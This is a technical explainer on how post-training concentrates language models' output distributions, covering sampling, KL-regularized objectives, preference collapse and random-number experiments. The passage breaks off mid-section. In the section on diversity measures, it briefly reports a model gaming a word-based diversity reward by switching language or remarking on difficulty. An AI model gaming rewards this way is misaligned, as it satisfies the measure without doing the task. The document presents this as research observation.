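# Output Distributions of Post-Trained Language Models: How Training Shapes Them and What Remains Unexplained

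## What an output distribution is and how training sets it

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and the reply a user sees is one draw from that output distribution. When a request has many equally good answers, a base model, which has only been pretrained on text, often spreads its probability widely, while the assistant built from it returns one answer nearly every time. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed these probabilities for Google's small open model gemma-3-4b when the prompt asks for a random whole number from 1 to 30. The base version gives each number a nearly equal chance, and the instruction-tuned version gives 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimals. Nothing in the request favours 17, and the base model gave it slightly less than an equal share.

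Such concentration rarely matters on tests with one correct answer. But *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that many real tasks have several valid answers or uncertainty that can't be removed, and that a single dominant answer hides the alternatives in those cases.

### From scores to a sampled token

Language models read and write text in tokens: words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. At each position the network outputs one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can have any size and either sign, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. With a temperature *T* included, it reads

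$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token *v* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits count. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability where it was, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The ranking stays the same, but the ratios between the probabilities grow. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Picking that token every time is called greedy decoding. As the temperature rises, the probabilities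 approach one third each.

Truncation sets some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero, which temperature never does. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the example at temperature 1, a *k* of 2 and a *p* of 0.9 both remove the third token and leave probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, presents top-p as a fix for top-k, because a fixed *k* lets in gibberish where the distribution is sharp and cuts good options where it is flat. Samplers truncate because small risks add up over many tokens. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, so a reply of 500 tokens almost certainly contains at least one of them, and the model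 then has to continue from the mistake.

A chatbot's sampler could therefore cause it to keep giving the same answer. In the number task, however, Ansari found that the model's own probabilities were already concentrated and that top-p truncation added little to that concentration.

### From tokens to answers

The softmax produces a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the text before it. The answer distribution assigns probabilities to complete answers, and several token sequences can usually express the same answer.

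Suppose a model writes "17" as two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 for "1", 0.4 for "7" after "1", and 0.9 for stopping after "17". The reply "17" then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The product includes the probability of stopping because otherwise every reply of "17" would also count as a reply of "1". If the model stops right after "1" with probability 0.05, the reply "1" has probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for a number with a space in front of it. If the reply with the space has probability 0.04, the answer 17 has a total probability of 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22.

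In principle, the sum should cover every way of cutting the answer into tokens, but the number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known. Ignoring the extra sequences seems to matter little in practice. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) that it changed a text's log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for long, complex words, though they tested only models available at the time. Ansari scores each number with and without the leading space and leaves out more unusual tokenizations, so the figures are lower bounds on the full probability.

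Temperature is applied to each token, so lowering it can make the most probable answer less probable. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A leads to two equally likely answers while B leads to one. The three answers then have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 at every token raises the probability of A to 0.69 and changes the answer probabilities to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.31, so the answer that was most probable becomes the least probable. Applying the same temperature to whole answers would have raised its probability to 0.47. Computing the answer distribution at another temperature therefore requires recomputing the softmax at each position, as Ansari does.

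Reasoning models write out a working text before they answer, and this adds another sum. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* as

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

where *z* runs over all the reasoning texts that could come first. Imagine only two. One has probability 0.6, settles on 17 and leaves that answer with probability 0.99; the other has probability 0.4, settles on 23 and leaves 17 with 0.01. The total for 17 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. A look at the next-token distribution after either text would show near-certainty, although the answer distribution is split roughly 60 to 40.

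Real models have far too many possible reasoning texts to list, so researchers sample some and count the answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) bases its method on the point that one text cannot show how much support an answer has across the others. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the same sum at each point of a half-written reasoning text, giving a series of distributions that leads up to the final answer. Researchers measure a different quantity when they switch the reasoning off. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, opens its reply with a reasoning marker with probability 0.99965 by default. Ansari had to close the reasoning block in the prompt to measure a direct answer, so the Qwen3 figures describe a mode that most users of the model never see.

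### What each stage of training supplies

**Pretraining** uses text written mostly by people. The loss falls when the network gives more probability to the token that actually came next. If a continuation follows some context 45% of the time, a well-fitted model gives it about 45%, so variety in the text should carry over to the model's outputs. The term "base model" is looser than it sounds, though. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI with public data and checkpoints for every stage. Its base models had a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and reasoning texts, so some of an assistant's habits may already be in the distribution that researchers treat as the starting point.

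**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** keeps the same loss but trains on prompts with example replies. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, written mainly by people, while the later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million, written mainly by other models. The replies for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 came largely from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. If the model that wrote the replies has a concentrated output distribution, a model that copies it perfectly will have one too.

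**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses on-policy text, meaning text the model itself generates. People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply they prefer. Training then shifts the language model's probability toward those of its own replies that score highly. These scores rank replies but, unlike the pretraining loss, don't specify how often each one should appear. The standard objective also subtracts a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for distance from a reference model, which is usually the model at the start of RLHF.

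**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** needs no reward model and, in its basic form, no new replies generated during training. It takes pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply and widens the gap between their log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. The replies often come from other models. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred replies from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Training Olmo 3 to imitate the larger model's replies directly made it worse at this stage, but training on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies improved it. Tülu 3, by comparison, included some replies from the model being trained.

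**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** also trains on the model's own replies, but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. The model attempts each question several times, and training moves probability toward the attempts that pass. If all or none of them pass, the model learns nothing from that question. A rare correct solution earns the same reward as a common one, so the check alone does not encourage the model to keep producing both.

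Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models drop the distance penalty at this stage to let the model explore further. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses this penalty to explain the popular view that reinforcement learning redistributes probability within the pretrained distribution. That view may still hold for runs without the penalty, but it would need a different argument.

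Developers also order and repeat these stages differently. In several 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, they train specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and merge their skills into a single student by on-policy distillation. The student writes the text, and the specialists' probabilities provide the training signal. A finding about post-training in one model may therefore not hold for a model trained with a different recipe.

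### Measuring the change

Take a question with two equally good answers, to which a base model gives 0.5 each and its post-trained version gives 0.9 and 0.1.

Entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, measures how spread out a single distribution is. Measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms, the entropy here falls from 1 to 0.47. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Here it is (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4, so 40% of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence, $D(P \parallel Q) = \sum P \log (P/Q)$, also compares two distributions, but its value depends on which one is *P*. It is 0.53 bits with the post-trained model as *P* and 0.74 bits with the base model as *P*.

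The order of the two distributions matters a great deal when a model stops giving an answer. Suppose the post-trained model instead gives the two answers probabilities of 1 and 0. The divergence is infinite with the base model as *P*, but only 1 bit with the post-trained model as *P*. Pretraining minimizes the divergence with the data as *P*, which becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to anything that occurs in the text. The RLHF penalty uses the model under training as *P*, so dropping a good answer increases the penalty by a modest, finite amount.

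A drop in entropy shows that a distribution has become more concentrated, but identifying which outputs gained probability takes another measurement. A model that assigns two outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same entropy as one that assigns them 0.1 and 0.9, although the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.8.

All of this assumes a list of possible answers, which stories and explanations don't have. For these, researchers sample several replies and measure how much they differ, and the result depends heavily on whether they compare words or meanings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares both for Olmo 3. The lexical measure counts distinct word sequences relative to the number expected by chance. The semantic measure converts each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the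 distances between vectors. On story writing, lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

A poor measure of diversity also causes problems when it is used as a training reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared a reward for distinct four-word sequences with one for distinct meanings. The two rewards led to similar quality, but the word-based one produced clearly less variety in meaning. On maths problems, the model increased its word-based reward by switching language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

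Semantic entropy is a compromise that groups replies by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that semantic entropy's correlation with word-based measures varied across models and datasets, as one would expect of measures that capture different things. Different measures of meaning can disagree too. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether two texts contradict each other, and by that test the stories from post-trained models remained logically distinct even though their meaning vectors had become more similar.

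### Three questions about the same distribution

Researchers can compute a model's output distribution without sampling error if the answers are short and the model's weights are public. For long replies, or for a chatbot available only through a company's interface, they have to estimate it from samples, which depend on both the model's probabilities and the sampler's settings.

Identifying which stage of training produced a feature of a model's output distribution requires checkpoints from between the stages. Few developers release these, and the stages are hard to separate even with them. In Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version lost most of its semantic variety at SFT, while DPO removed more from the version that answers directly. The two versions went through the same kinds of training on different data, which suggests that the data caused the difference. But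 SFT for the direct version started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, so their training histories are not independent. Comparisons with a base model are also hard to interpret. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which collected one-word answers from 105 models, observes that part of the change between a base model and its SFT version is learning to answer at all.

Researchers have the least evidence about which computation in the network produces the output distribution. To identify that computation, they have to alter the network's internal activity while it runs and check whether the output probabilities change as their explanation predicts. Measuring a probability of 1.000 on 17 does not show which components raise the logits that lead to "17" above those for "16", and neither would proving that a particular training stage created the preference.

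## What the training objectives predict

Each stage of training adjusts the network to lower a loss or raise a score. For the main objectives, a short calculation gives the optimal output distribution. Comparing it with a real model's distribution helps separate concentration due to the objective from concentration with some other cause. For imitation, the optimal distribution reproduces the variety of the training text. For training on a reward, it shifts probability toward high-scoring replies by an amount that depends heavily on the penalty weight β.

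### Imitation reproduces frequencies

Pretraining and SFT both minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose continuation A follows some context 70% of the time and continuation B follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives A probability *q*, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The slope is zero where 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), which means *q* = 0.7, and the loss there is 0.61. A model that gives each continuation 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. One that gives A 0.99 has a loss of 1.39, because the loss is very large whenever B occurs. Putting all the probability on the most common continuation would maximize the number of correct guesses, but it would make the expected loss infinite.

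The same holds for any number of continuations. If *p* is the distribution in the data and *H* is entropy, then

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H(p) + D(p \parallel q)$$

Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The argument applies to each context separately, and a model that is right in every context also has the right distribution over complete replies. (This is also the usual reason to expect good calibration from base models, which a later section examines.)

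SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. If one teacher model wrote all the replies, the student minimizes the loss by matching that teacher's distribution at the sampling temperature the developers used. With two teachers, the target is a mixture of their distributions, weighted by how many examples each supplied. If one teacher always answers 17 to a request for a random number, the other always answers 7, and the first wrote three quarters of the replies, the best student gives 17 a probability of 0.75 and 7 a probability of 0.25. More examples from the same teachers won't add a third number. This is a realistic concern because two models wrote most of the replies used to train Olmo 3's reasoning version.

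However, a real SFT dataset usually has only one reply per prompt, so that reply has a frequency of 100%. A network that memorized its examples would become far more concentrated than the teacher. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) studied the effect of limited data in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt are identical and equals the sum of the squared reply probabilities.

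Limited data can raise or lower this measure. Suppose a target gives two answers probability 0.5 each, and half of all training runs end at 0.6 and 0.4 while the other half end at 0.4 and 0.6. The average over runs matches the target, but each model gives the same answer twice with probability 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the target. Random error therefore makes models look too concentrated. A model that starts out flatter than its target and sees too few examples stays too flat. Skobelev and colleagues fitted 100 small networks at each of 100 dataset sizes, on two artificial languages with known probabilities, and found both kinds of error.

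They also fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the survey respondents. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, where they compared the similarity of whole programs, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level and moved toward it, whether they began above or below it.

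A theorem in the same paper explains why this has to happen if the fit is good enough. The gap between the two collision probabilities is at most $\sqrt{D(p \parallel q)}$, with the divergence in natural-log units. If ten answers are equally likely in the data and the divergence is 0.01, the model's collision probability is at most 0.2, as if it had at least five equally likely answers. The bound also holds when the target is concentrated, so SFT can remove variety when such a model wrote the replies, even though it can restore variety when people wrote them. If a teacher's collision probability is 0.9, a student with the same divergence from it must have a collision probability of at least 0.8.

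### The optimum under a reward and a penalty

If training maximizes reward alone, the optimal model always gives the highest-scoring reply, because expected reward is an average weighted by the probability of each reply. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two replies, the first of which 51% of raters prefer. An accurate reward model scores the first reply slightly higher, so a language model that maximizes this reward gives that reply every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this outcome distribution collapse.

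With the KL penalty included, the standard RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π is the distribution under training and *r* is the reward. To find the best π, write *r* as β log exp(*r*/β) and move it inside the other logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The expression in the denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let *Z* be its sum, and define

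$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes −β *D*(π ∥ π\*) + β log *Z*. Since *Z* doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which is when π equals π\*. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, the reference model is the prior and exp(*r*/β) serves as the evidence.

DPO relies on the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π\*/π_ref) plus a constant, so DPO can fit the language model directly to the preference pairs. Its target belongs to the same family, but a finite set of pairs may determine that target poorly.

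If two answers have reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the optimum multiplies the odds of the second answer by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is its reward advantage over the first.

| β | Equal rewards | Second answer scores 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.58 and 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.17 and 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.00007 and 0.99993 |

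If two answers have equal rewards, the factor is 1 for any β. Otherwise, it depends heavily on β. A small reward advantage for the second answer barely changes the probabilities when β is 1, but nearly eliminates the first answer when β is 0.01.

Under this formula, every answer that has some probability under the reference model keeps some at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but the remaining probability can be very small. In the last row of the table, which meets the condition, a user would have to ask about 15,000 times to expect the first answer once. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better explanation. Maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward one outcome, and the penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing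 each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the outcomes' probabilities proportional to their rewards. Rewards of 1 and 1.1 would then give probabilities of about 0.48 and 0.52.

### Why common settings favour one answer

The formula allows a varied optimum, but whether the optimum is varied in practice depends on the rewards, the reference probabilities and β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that developers' usual choices mostly don't produce a varied optimum. Their argument covers two common cases.

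In the first case, the rewards differ and β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues take 0.001 as a common value. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model but differ by 0.1 in reward, the odds are then more than 10^43 to 1 in favor of the higher-reward answer. A learned reward model gives almost any two replies slightly different scores, so at this setting even noise in the scores would be enough to make one reply dominate.

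The second case is typical of RLVR, where correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. At the optimum, correct answers have the same probabilities relative to each other as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one correct solution is 15 times as probable as another before training, it is still 15 times as probable at the optimum, and lowering β to encourage exploration does not change that ratio. The optimum is concentrated on one correct answer only if the reference model already gave that answer much more probability than the other correct ones. If the reference model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two correct answers, the optimum does too.

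This second case can't explain the random-number example by itself. Gemma's base version gave the numbers from 1 to 30 nearly equal probabilities, and a reward that was equal for all of them would preserve those probabilities. From equal probabilities, raising 17 to a probability that rounds to 1.000 takes a reward advantage of about 11β over every other number. That advantage would be 0.55 at a β of 0.05, which is conspicuous, but only 0.011 at a β of 0.001, which no developer would notice. The reference model in RLHF is usually the SFT model, which may already have favoured 17, so the advantage needed could be even smaller.

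When one of two answers has a higher reward but a lower reference probability, the optimized distribution gives both equal probability at exactly one β, which is the reward difference divided by the difference in log reference probability. In the two-answer example, this is 0.1 / ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.25, as in the second row of the table. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this formula in a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where it gives β = 0.132. In the optimized distribution, the more probable answer did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

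The direction of the KL penalty, which many researchers have blamed instead, makes no difference to the resulting distribution if the divergence is minimized all the way to zero. Textbooks describe reverse KL, the standard direction, with the model under training first, as seeking one mode. Forward KL, with the reference model first, has a reputation for covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, to data with several peaks. A language model is flexible enough to represent several peaks.

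With a reward in the objective, the two penalties do have different optima. For forward KL the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant Λ lies above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. In the two-answer example with a 0.1 advantage, this formula gives the second answer about 0.76 at a β of 0.05, 0.94 at 0.01 and 0.994 at 0.001. The forward penalty also leads to concentration, then, but far more gradually, because the weaker answer's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β and not exponentially. The choice of direction isn't irrelevant, even if it doesn't rescue variety at the settings developers use. Some developers may not know which one they have: GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method,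 may have estimated the forward penalty when its designers meant to use the reverse one.

The paper's remedy changes the rewards. It picks the good answer with the highest reference probability as an anchor and gives every other good answer a bonus of β times the gap between the anchor's reference log-probability and its own. In the two-answer example with equal rewards, the second answer gets a bonus of β ln 1.5, which makes the optimal probabilities 0.5 and 0.5. Training a small Qwen3 model this way on chat requests raised the number of distinct answers on a creative test set from 3.88 with an ordinary method to 4.14 with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one. A diversity measure based on semantic embeddings hardly changed.

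### Matching the raters' preferences

Keeping the reference model's ratios sounds harmless, but Xiao and colleagues regard it as a bias. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

A 51% preference for one reply over another corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.04. Xiao and colleagues want the language model to give the two replies in proportions of 51% to 49%, at least when the answer is a matter of opinion, and they call this preference matching.

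The KL-penalized optimum has this property only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both replies equal probability. If the reference model does so but β is 0.01, the factor exp(0.04/0.01) turns a 51–49 preference into about 98–2. If β is 1 but the reference model gives the first reply 99% of the pair's combined probability, the second reply's share at the optimum is about 2%, even if 70% of raters prefer it. As the reference model's split approaches 100–0, the raters' preferences stop affecting the result, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Stopping training early reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the optimum itself is skewed. Replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't help.

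To find a regularizer that does work, they start from the desired result. Let *R*(π) be an unknown term to add to the reward. At the optimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to each reply's probability must equal a common constant, so

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}$$

Preference matching requires *r*ᵢ to equal log πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once more gives

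$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

The solution is *R*(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π over replies is the entropy, so the right regularizer is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference model.

Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, with this regularizer and no reference model, and it wrote unreadable text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is per token, was 2,343, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. The standard penalty probably helped by keeping the model away from nonsense. Nearly all possible token sequences are nonsense, and a reward model trained on readable replies can't score them reliably.

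Their practical version uses the entropy term only for replies whose reference probability exceeds a threshold and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. They measured the mismatch as the KL divergence between how the language model and the reward model split probability between two replies. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so more than half of it remained in both models.

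The evidence that preference collapse occurs in practice is harder to interpret. For random pairs of replies, Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model usually put nearly all of the pair's probability on one reply, while the reward model's split was much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this, since each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by another number below one. But a lopsided split between two texts doesn't show a lopsided split between opinions, because a model could express the minority view often while spreading it over thousands of wordings, each very improbable. The pairwise comparison doesn't measure the answer distribution, which is the relevant quantity for opinions.

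### A taste for familiar text

Xiao and colleagues assume that the reward model is accurate and look for the fault in the objective. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look for it in the preference data. (They also propose a prompting method, which a later section covers.) Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will tend to choose the more typical of two equally good replies. Zhang and colleagues model this by splitting the reward into the reply's true usefulness and a bonus for typicality:

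$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The reference model's log-probability stands in for typicality, since a model trained on a vast amount of text should give ordinary phrasing a higher probability. Putting this reward into the KL-penalized optimum produces the factor exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

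Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1. Among equally useful replies, this works like applying a temperature below 1 to whole replies. With an exponent of 2, reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. Unlike equal rewards, this account can therefore explain why, among equally good answers, one that is slightly more probable under the reference model becomes much more probable than the others after training.

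In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and computed each reply's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used the difference in log-probability to predict, with a logistic regression, which reply in each pair was rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the log-probability difference multiplied a reply's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

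A second test measured how often a base model assigns higher probability to the reply that raters preferred. Across five base models and four preference datasets, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance is 50%. This test is weaker than the first because it doesn't match replies on correctness, so base models may simply assign higher probability to better replies. In addition, GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of the datasets.

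The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but α may reflect more than a preference for familiar text. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or relevance, and the clearer one may also be more probable. Rewarding clarity isn't a bias, but it would affect the distribution in the same way.

A larger difficulty is that the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply, while the regression used the average per token. The two are equal for a one-token answer, where an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.05 give an exponent of 12.4, enough to raise a probability of 0.6 to 0.99. For a 100-token reply, the bonus per unit of total log-probability is 100 times smaller, so the exponent is about 1.11, equivalent to a temperature of 0.9 on whole replies. The measured bias could therefore account for severe concentration in very short answers, but it predicts a mild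 effect for long replies unless β is much smaller.

The formula also assumes that the same model is both the standard of typicality and the reference for the penalty. If raters' tastes follow the base model but the penalty uses the SFT model, the optimum is the SFT model's distribution multiplied by the base model's raised to the power α/β. The typicality term doesn't single out 17 for Gemma in either version, because the base model gave 17 slightly less than an equal share, so sharpening its distribution would favour some other number.

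An entropy bonus counteracts this sharpening. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding one with weight η to the standard objective raises the reference distribution to the power β/(β + η), which flattens the distribution because the exponent is below 1. With the typicality term included, the exponent becomes (β + α)/(β + η). Setting η = α would cancel the bias exactly, if developers knew α and if it were the same for every kind of prompt.

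### Where the objective gives no prediction

Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models drop the KL penalty. The derivation then no longer applies. Suppose two answers earn the same top reward. With any positive β, however small, the optimum splits probability between them 0.6 to 0.4. When β is zero, every split has the same expected reward, including 0.5 to 0.5 and 1 to 0, so the split that training reaches must depend on the starting point, the replies it happens to sample and how each update moves probability, which a later section covers.

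Training can also fail to reach an optimum that the objective specifies. GX-Chen and colleagues kept the penalty, tried several values of β, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number that is either 1 or 2. The reward was 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Since both numbers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers, which is not the optimum for any value of β. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model favoured, and at least one settled on 2. With the modified rewards, many runs kept the two numbers close to equally likely.

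Stopping too early doesn't obviously explain the result either. A run that moved straight from the reference model to the optimum would keep the ratio between the answers 1 and 2 constant, because it is the same at both ends. In these runs, the ratio changed and didn't return to its starting value. The objective's optimum didn't predict where they ended up, even in a task with two short answers and a perfectly reliable reward.

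All of these derivations also assume that training can set the distribution for each prompt without affecting any other. In a real network, every prompt shares the same weights. If RLHF included no requests for a random number, it never applied the reward or the penalty to such a request, and the model's answer to one is a side effect of training on other prompts.

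## Measured choices among equally valid answers

When all the possible answers are equally good, favouring one of them can't make a model more accurate. The simplest cases are requests for a random number or a coin flip, which researchers have used since 2022 to compare language models before and after post-training. In these comparisons, post-training nearly always concentrates probability on fewer answers. It also tends to change which answer the model favours most, which is harder to explain.

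### The first reports and a wrong cause

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a later instruction-following model. When the prompt asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number. Entirely different wordings often changed text-davinci-002's most likely number, but it was usually 97, 33 or 42 and had a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.

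Imitation of people might explain this, since people are poor at choosing at random. But text-davinci-002 also favoured the highest number when the prompt described someone reading out the roll of a fair die. It came close to an even distribution when the prompt looked like a Python session.

The post originally blamed RLHF, even in its title. Later that month, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this, stating that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. The company then described its method as SFT on human-written replies and on model-written replies that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and adds that OpenAI used RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

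That allowed a more direct test, which researchers at Conjecture reported in March 2023 in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The RLHF model, text-davinci-003, did not share the supervised model's preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

These results don't rule out the possibility that RLHF makes outputs less varied. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only some of the tokens, so the entropies were uncertain. Readers also pointed out that the first version of the comparison used the wrong base model, since both tuned models came from code-davinci-002. One reader had written poetry with both tuned models and found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive. This reader noted that poems can all end up alike even if the model had several likely options at each word.

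SFT can also pass on concentration from one model to another. In a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a reader quoted Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, as saying that the highly rated replies came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up its concentration from them.

The probabilities in these posts were real measurements, but the claims about their cause rested on guesses about training that OpenAI had not described. People guessed wrong about both the training method and the base model. For months, janus had discussed the supposed effect of RLHF with dozens of people, and none of them corrected the mistake. A sounder approach is to compare a model that has public weights with tuned versions known to be built from it.

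### Tuned versions of one base model

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions: Meta's own and the SFT, DPO and final versions from the open Tülu 3 recipe. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid replies. At both sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the base model came closest to choosing each number equally often. The tuned versions were roughly ten or more times further from an equal split on a chi-squared measure, which adds up squared differences between observed and expected counts. Meta's tuned version answered 7 most of the time, and the SFT version deviated least of the four. Every 70-billion-parameter version chose less evenly than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

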